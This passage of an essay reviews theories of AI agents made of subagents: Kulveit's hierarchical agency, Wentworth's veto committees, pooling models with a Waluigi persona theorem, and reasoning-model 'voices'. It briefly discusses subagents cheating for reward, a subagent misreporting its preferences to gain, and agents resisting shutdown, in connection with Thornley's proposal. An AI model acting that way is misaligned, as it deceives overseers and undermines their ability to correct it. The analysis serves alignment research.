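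Critics object that words such as "goal" and "cognition" add nothing to an explanation based on chemistry and feedback. A thermostat also returns a room to a set temperature, and local signals between tissues might correct a tadpole's face without any cell or tissue representing the correct shape. Levin argues that goal language is justified if it helps biologists predict and control what tissues do. If a goal is just the outcome that behaviour steers towards, the tadpole's tissues have one, but the experiment doesn't show that they compare possible outcomes or have anything like values.

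### Where the comparison with designed systems fails

Natural selection needs reproduction and heredity, and many parts of artificial systems have neither. The research assistant's searching subagent leaves no offspring, so it may learn to cheat because cheating is rewarded, but not because cheats leave more copies. The frozen writing subagent cannot evolve. The Price equation applies more directly to population-based training, which copies successful learners and replaces the others, and to notes that agents copy from one shared memory to another.

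Biological remedies do not transfer automatically to artificial agents. Natural selection favors cooperation between identical cells because a cell that helps its clone also helps spread copies of its own genes. Two subagents with identical weights can still work against each other if each earns a separate reward, since neither benefits from the other's success. A designer has to build that benefit in, for instance through difference rewards. The separate germ line has a closer counterpart in agents that, when a job ends, discard everything they learned during it. A harmful habit can ruin one job but cannot build up over many, a protection that an agent with lasting memory lacks.

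Unlike evolution, designers can rewrite a part's objective without waiting for a helpful mutation. But they should be careful about taking encouragement from nature, because the organisms available for study come from lineages that controlled their internal conflicts well enough to survive. Lineages that failed may have left no trace.

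## Can parts with different goals form one agent?

Parts can act as one while their goals still conflict. A company can follow a steady plan even though its sales and legal departments disagree about most contracts and keep their own aims. Several researchers have asked when such a group counts as one agent, and what its members gain or lose by belonging to it.

### The call for a theory of hierarchical agency

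Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "hierarchical agency" for systems in which at least two layers are worth describing as agents, such as a state and its citizens. He calls the whole a superagent. To decide whether a group is an agent, he borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is whether treating the group as having beliefs and goals helps us predict what it does. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a superagent from a crowd.

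Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that describes both layers with the same kind of object. If employees are modeled as agents, their company should be too, rather than as a contract. The theory should also allow for partial alignment, where the layers share some goals and differ on others. And it should let each layer change the other's goals, since a company may try to make its employees more loyal while they try to change what the company does. Kulveit compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of what conflict involves. He hopes a good theory could even express whether a superagent is kind to its subagents or merely suppresses them.

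One commenter objected that a collection of agents is a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expects the first very capable AI systems to have separate components, but thinks calling those components agents will explain little. Kulveit expects such systems to be composite in much the way he thinks a mind is, but neither he nor the commenter offered an experiment.

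A related doubt is whether the lower layers matter if the top layer holds the power. Kulveit replied that an agent's place in the order of composition is independent of its power. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is a superagent made of students, but it is much weaker than they are. He also defended the need for mathematics, on the grounds that a formula is less likely than a plain-language instruction to change meaning under heavy training. A developer could tell a model to change itself so that what it reads surprises it less, but the model's understanding of "surprise" might shift during training.

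Another commenter suggested a test for when a system of agents has a common purpose. A decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails by tossing a coin, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each player's toss can show intent, because tossing is the best choice for a player who thinks the opponent would foresee any definite choice. Tossing would then win half the time, and a definite choice would never win. But the pair's joint decision shows no intent. Its result is an average over four definite outcomes, and an average cannot be better than the best of them, so no shared preference makes two tosses the single best choice. If both players chose heads without tossing, the pair could count as one agent that wanted two heads.

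### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gives a more concrete account in *Why Subagents?*. His superagent is a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Suppose the research assistant's choice of draft depends on two members, one that scores accuracy and one that scores brevity.

| Draft | Accuracy score | Brevity score |
|---|---|---|
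| Long | 8 | 3 |
| Long and careless | 7 | 2 |
| Short | 3 | 8 |

The accuracy member vetoes a switch from the long draft to the short one, and the brevity member vetoes the reverse, so the assistant keeps whichever draft it started with.

No single score could produce these choices. The committee won't switch between the long and short drafts in either direction, so a single score would have to rate them equally. The same is true of the short and careless drafts, so all three would need equal scores. But the committee does replace the careless draft with the long one. Its preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor rates them equally.

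An agent with inconsistent preferences can make a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave it worse off. If it swapped the long draft for the short one, and then the short one for the careless one, it would have a draft it likes less than the long one. The committee avoids this because every change it accepts leaves each member's score at least as high as before, so no series of accepted changes can lower anyone's score.

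*Why Subagents?* also claims the reverse, that a committee of this type can represent any consistent preferences. The method represents the options as points in space, arranged so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher along every dimension. Each dimension then becomes one member's score. The smallest number of dimensions that works, called the order dimension, is the size of the smallest possible committee, which here is two. Wentworth had been asking what the world's financial markets maximise. He concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit even if it maximises nothing as a whole and each of its traders maximises something.

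The reverse claim concerns what an outsider can infer from an agent's choices, and it doesn't show that the agent has parts. An agent might lack a preference between options because it has too little information or time to compare them. An outsider could still describe it as a committee, even though nothing inside it corresponds to the members.

### Do the vetoes last?

Wentworth returned to the subject in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that a committee with vetoes can miss gains that all its members would welcome, even though it cannot be led into a sure loss. Suppose that in half of the assistant's jobs it could switch to a draft that scores 1 point lower on accuracy and 4 points higher on brevity, and that in the other half the numbers are reversed. The member whose score would fall vetoes the switch every time. If the two agreed in advance to allow both switches, each would gain 1.5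 points per job on average. They would then act like a single agent that adds up the two scores, and the committee's preferences would no longer be incomplete.

The members must agree before they know which job they face, and the agreement must bind them afterwards, because a member that loses out on that job would prefer to use its veto. Many real committees cannot make such a binding agreement in advance.

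Critics also question whether an agent without real members would want such a deal. Before he has children, a man may not mind which of many possible children he will have. Once he has a daughter, he would refuse a reward for going back in time and having a different child. The argument for a deal suggests that he should promise beforehand to take the reward, but it isn't clear that he makes a mistake if he doesn't. Defenders of incomplete preferences have also proved that an agent with such preferences can avoid sure losses in decision problems of any size by planning ahead with a suitable rule. They think anyone who expects these preferences to vanish must show that the agent itself prefers the deal, not only that its imagined members do. This is easy to show in the example with drafts if the agent ranks gambles by the average of each score. An agent that doesn't judge gambles this way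 may have no reason to agree to the deal.

The dispute bears on a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to train AI agents to lack any preference about when people shut them down, so that they neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Rating early and late shutdown exactly equally would not be enough, because any small advantage to one would make the agent prefer it. A missing preference can survive such an advantage, just as the committee refused to trade the short draft for either the good or the careless version of the long one. One can picture Thornley's agent as a committee whose members each care only about the worlds where shutdown comes at one particular time. If such members would strike a deal, the agent might come to care about when shutdown happens.

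### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) meet Kulveit's demand for one kind of object at every layer by treating both an agent and a group of agents as a probability distribution over outcomes. They borrow from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to make them happen. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to stroking one.

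Suppose agent *i* gives outcome *o* the probability P_i(o), and has a weight β_i in the group, where the weights add up to 1. There are two standard ways to combine the agents:

- Linear pooling takes the weighted average, P(o) = Σ β_i P_i(o).
- Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its agent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Linear pooling is like choosing one agent at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling is closer to Wentworth's vetoes, because one agent can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. Many networks also pool logarithmically when they add up scores from several components and convert the total into probabilities in the usual way.

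An agent's welfare from an outcome is log P_i(o), the logarithm of the probability that it gives that outcome. The welfare gap is how much better the agent does in the group than by itself:

Δ_i = Σ P(o) log P_i(o) − Σ P_i(o) log P_i(o)

The first sum is the agent's average welfare when outcomes follow the group's distribution, and the second is its average when they follow its own. If the gap is positive for every member, everybody gains by belonging. (A factored objective, by contrast, concerns whether a change in one part's action helps the whole.)

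### When every member gains

Suppose two parts of the research assistant, a newspaper agent and a blog agent, influence which source it quotes, with equal weights. Both favour council minutes. The newspaper agent also likes newspapers but barely tolerates blogs, and the blog agent has the reverse preferences.

| Source quoted | Newspaper agent | Blog agent | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
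| Newspaper | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.1505 |
| Blog | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.1505 |
| Council minutes | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.953 | 0.699 |
| Each agent's welfare gap | | | +0.086 | −0.853 |

The logarithmic column takes a few steps:

1. With equal weights, the unscaled value for newspapers is √(0.3 × 0.001), or 0.0173. Blogs get the same value, and minutes get 0.699.
2. These add up to 0.7336. Dividing each by this total gives 0.024, 0.024 and 0.953.
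3. By itself, the newspaper agent has an average welfare of 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.001 ln 0.001 + 0.699 ln 0.699 = −0.6184.
4. With the pool's probabilities in place of its own, the average is −0.5327, so the agent gains about 0.086 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce.) The blog agent gains the same amount by symmetry.

Both agents gain because each nearly vetoes the other's favourite source, which leaves the one they agree on. For the newspaper agent, about 25 percentage points of probability move from newspapers to minutes, which it likes better, for a gain of 0.215. Another 2 points move from newspapers to blogs, for a loss of 0.129. Under linear pooling, the assistant quotes a blog 15% of the time, and the newspaper agent's strong dislike of blogs outweighs everything else.

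Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging different distributions always produces one that is more spread out than the originals are on average, and spreading probability over outcomes that some members rate as unlikely lowers those members' welfare.

With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails too. If agent *i* gives the first outcome a probability of x_i and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap reduces to

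Δ_i = (x − x_i) × log(x_i / (1 − x_i))

and x always lies between the two agents' probabilities. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights the pool gives 0.786, so the agent at 0.6 gains 0.075 and the one at 0.9 loses 0.250. If the agents favour different outcomes, both lose. Two agents with only two options have no third outcome to agree on, and so no equivalent of the council minutes.

With three or more outcomes, groups in which every agent gains exist for any number of agents and any weights that don't give one agent everything. The proof constructs them much like the example, with one outcome that all the agents consider likely and, for each agent, another that only it favours. But some agents cannot form such a group under any positive weights. Suppose three agents each give 98% probability to a different outcome and 1% to each of the others. With equal weights, the pool gives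 each outcome a probability of one third, and each agent loses about 3 nats.

### Splitting a part into further parts

Kulveit wants a theory that works for agents within agents within agents. Lee and colleagues show that one can replace an agent with several smaller ones without changing the group's behaviour, as long as the smaller ones pool to the original and split its weight between them. The replacement may not preserve the members' welfare, though, because a group in which every agent gains can contain an agent whose own parts lose.

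For example, the newspaper agent can be split into two equal halves that share its view of newspapers and minutes, but the strict half rates blogs 100 times lower and the relaxed half 100 times higher (before rescaling). Pooling the halves gives the original agent, so the assistant quotes the same sources as before. The newspaper agent still gains 0.086 and the relaxed half gains 0.342, but the strict half loses 0.029. A whole can therefore benefit its members while harming some of the parts that make up those members, much as a trade union can accept a deal that hurts some of the workers it represents.

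Splitting an agent that gains does damage only if the parts differ fairly sharply from it. Exact copies of the agent also gain, as do parts that differ from it only slightly. However, the members of a group cannot all gain if they are all slight variations on the group's own distribution, except in one special case.

Another of the paper's theorems makes it harder to apply the theory to real models. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different parts. A researcher can even choose some of the parts in advance and find others that make up the difference. For example, an assistant that never quotes blogs could be split into a subagent that loves blogs and others that cancel it out. So a model's output fitting a particular set of subagents is no evidence that they exist.

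### Likely outcomes and wanted outcomes

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that an agent's welfare is the log-probability it assigns. Lee and colleagues defend this by pointing out that developers train language models to give high probability to the text in their training data. But a training objective need not be the trained model's goal. A model trained to match text that people wrote doesn't necessarily benefit when something it considers likely happens. Later reinforcement learning also uses other rewards.

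The assumption also fails to distinguish what a subagent expects from what it wants. A subagent searching for a small town's traffic counts may want to find them but doubt that they exist. Under this definition, it would do well by not finding them.

An agent can also gain without cooperating. If the newspaper agent squares its own probabilities and rescales them, its favourite outcomes become more likely and its welfare rises by 0.129, compared with 0.086 from joining the blog agent. It would gain most, 0.260, if the assistant always quoted minutes. Part of the benefit of pooling in the example therefore comes from the pool's probabilities being more concentrated than its members'. An agent that wanted variety, and so gave every outcome the same probability, could never gain or lose.

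Finally, the theory does not cover learning. It describes how fixed agents with fixed weights combine at a single step, such as the choice of one word, so it does not meet Kulveit's demand that goals be able to change in either direction. Learning could easily upset the results. If the newspaper agent learned to claim that it gave blogs a probability of one in a billion, the pool would give blogs almost no probability, and the newspaper agent's gain would rise from 0.086 to 0.240. This lie also helps the blog agent a little, because it makes minutes more likely, but other lies might not. The simulated animal with four separate drives also depended on honest reports from its parts.

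Richard Ngo, a co-author of the theory, has also made informal proposals that focus more on incentives. He thinks of an agent as a coalition whose members need rules that let them cooperate without rewarding exaggeration. He prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that do different jobs would be hierarchical but wouldn't work the same way at every scale. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and a country into provinces. These ideas are a research direction for now, and the published theorems don't establish them.

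### Luigi and Waluigi

The theory's best-known application concerns personas, the characters a language model can adopt. Users have reported that after developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to make it act out the opposite. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games.

Lee and colleagues treat Luigi and Waluigi as two parts of a logarithmic pool, and ask what happens when a developer raises Luigi's weight but the model's behaviour has to stay close to what it was. Something must then offset the change. Let v stand for a part's log-probabilities minus their average under the model, so that it shows which outcomes the part favours. If Luigi's weight rises by δ and ε limits the change in behaviour, the weight of an opposed part must rise by at least about

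(δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) / |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|

where ‖v_L‖ measures how strong Luigi's preferences are and ⟨v_W, v_L⟩ measures how far Waluigi's overlap with them (it is negative for an opposed part). The bound holds for small changes and assumes that no other helpful part loses weight.

For example, a pool might consist of Luigi with a weight of 0.3, his exact opposite, Waluigi, with 0.1, and a neutral part with 0.6 that rates all outcomes equally. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.4 and behaviour must not change, Waluigi's has to rise to 0.2, and the neutral part's falls to 0.4. Luigi's weight still exceeds Waluigi's by 0.2.

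This new description doesn't make the model more hostile, since each outcome has the same probability as before. A larger weight for Waluigi might make hostility easier to bring out with the right prompt, but that would require a further assumption about how prompts affect the weights.

The conditions also matter more than the paper's summary suggests. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed part and that no other part loses weight. Under those assumptions, Luigi and Waluigi cannot both gain weight, because the weights must add up to 1. The result still holds if the weight they gain comes from neutral parts, as in the example. If it comes from other helpful parts, Waluigi may not need to gain any. For instance, a developer could move weight from one Luigi to an identical one. The bound may also require nothing if developers let behaviour change substantially,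 which is usually the reason for training a model.

A second theorem compares two ways to make harmful outcomes less likely when the total change to the model is limited. To a first approximation, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces their likelihood more than strengthening the helpful persona alone. An intuitive reason is that training can then also push the model away from the hostile persona. The theorem doesn't account for the risk of making a model hostile, or the chance that the suppression fails outside the situations used in training.

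Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that their parts correspond to circuits or personas in any real model. No one has tested whether training for helpfulness raises the weight of an opposite that researchers can identify independently, or whether deliberately bringing out a hostile persona works better in practice. Researchers would have to fix their method for finding personas before training starts, because a suitable decomposition always exists afterwards.

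### Several voices in one reasoning model

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, might provide better evidence about parts. Their working often reads like an argument, with remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these models reason well partly because they simulate several viewpoints that question one another.

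One study collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Another language model then assessed the reasoning in each answer. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning and differences between problems, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. Both habits were more common on harder problems. The judging model also identified separate voices in the reasoning and assigned them personalities. In one attempt to rewrite a sentence, it counted seven voices, including an inventive one that proposed wordings and a sceptical one that objected when those wordings changed the meaning.

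To test whether conversation helps, Kim and colleagues strengthened a feature inside a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1 while it solved number puzzles. The feature is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and fell to 23.8% when they pushed the feature the other way. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features also raised accuracy, but only by about 4 points more than strengthening features unrelated to conversation.

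They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. The model nonetheless began to question itself and express conflicting views. It reconciled those views little more than before, and the researchers suggest that its approaches competed without combining effectively. Models that had first been trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue group scored 38% and the monologue group 28%. In a second family of small models, the dialogue group reached 40% while the monologue group levelled off at around 18%.

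This is good evidence that a conversational style can help small models learn, and that rewarding right answers can produce that style. The evidence for separate viewpoints is weaker. The judge was fairly accurate on transcripts of human debates, attributing 82% of the words correctly with two speakers and 69% with four. But a model's reasoning, unlike those debates, has no record of separate speakers to check the judge against. The change that made the model sound surprised also made it check its results far more often, so the extra checking may explain some of the improvement. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

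A model that reasons in several voices does not necessarily have several goals. The same weights produce all the voices, and training rewarded them together for the same answer. A novelist can write a convincing quarrel without wanting both sides to win. To test whether a sceptical voice steers towards anything, researchers could delete its objection halfway through the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the same objection returned in new words, and still returned when the problem was altered to make it less obvious, that would be some evidence that the voice is a subagent.

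The experiments don't test the pooling theory either. The theory's agents combine at every word, whereas the voices in a reasoning model take turns over many sentences and can respond to what came before. A theory of how these voices form one agent would need to include that exchange.
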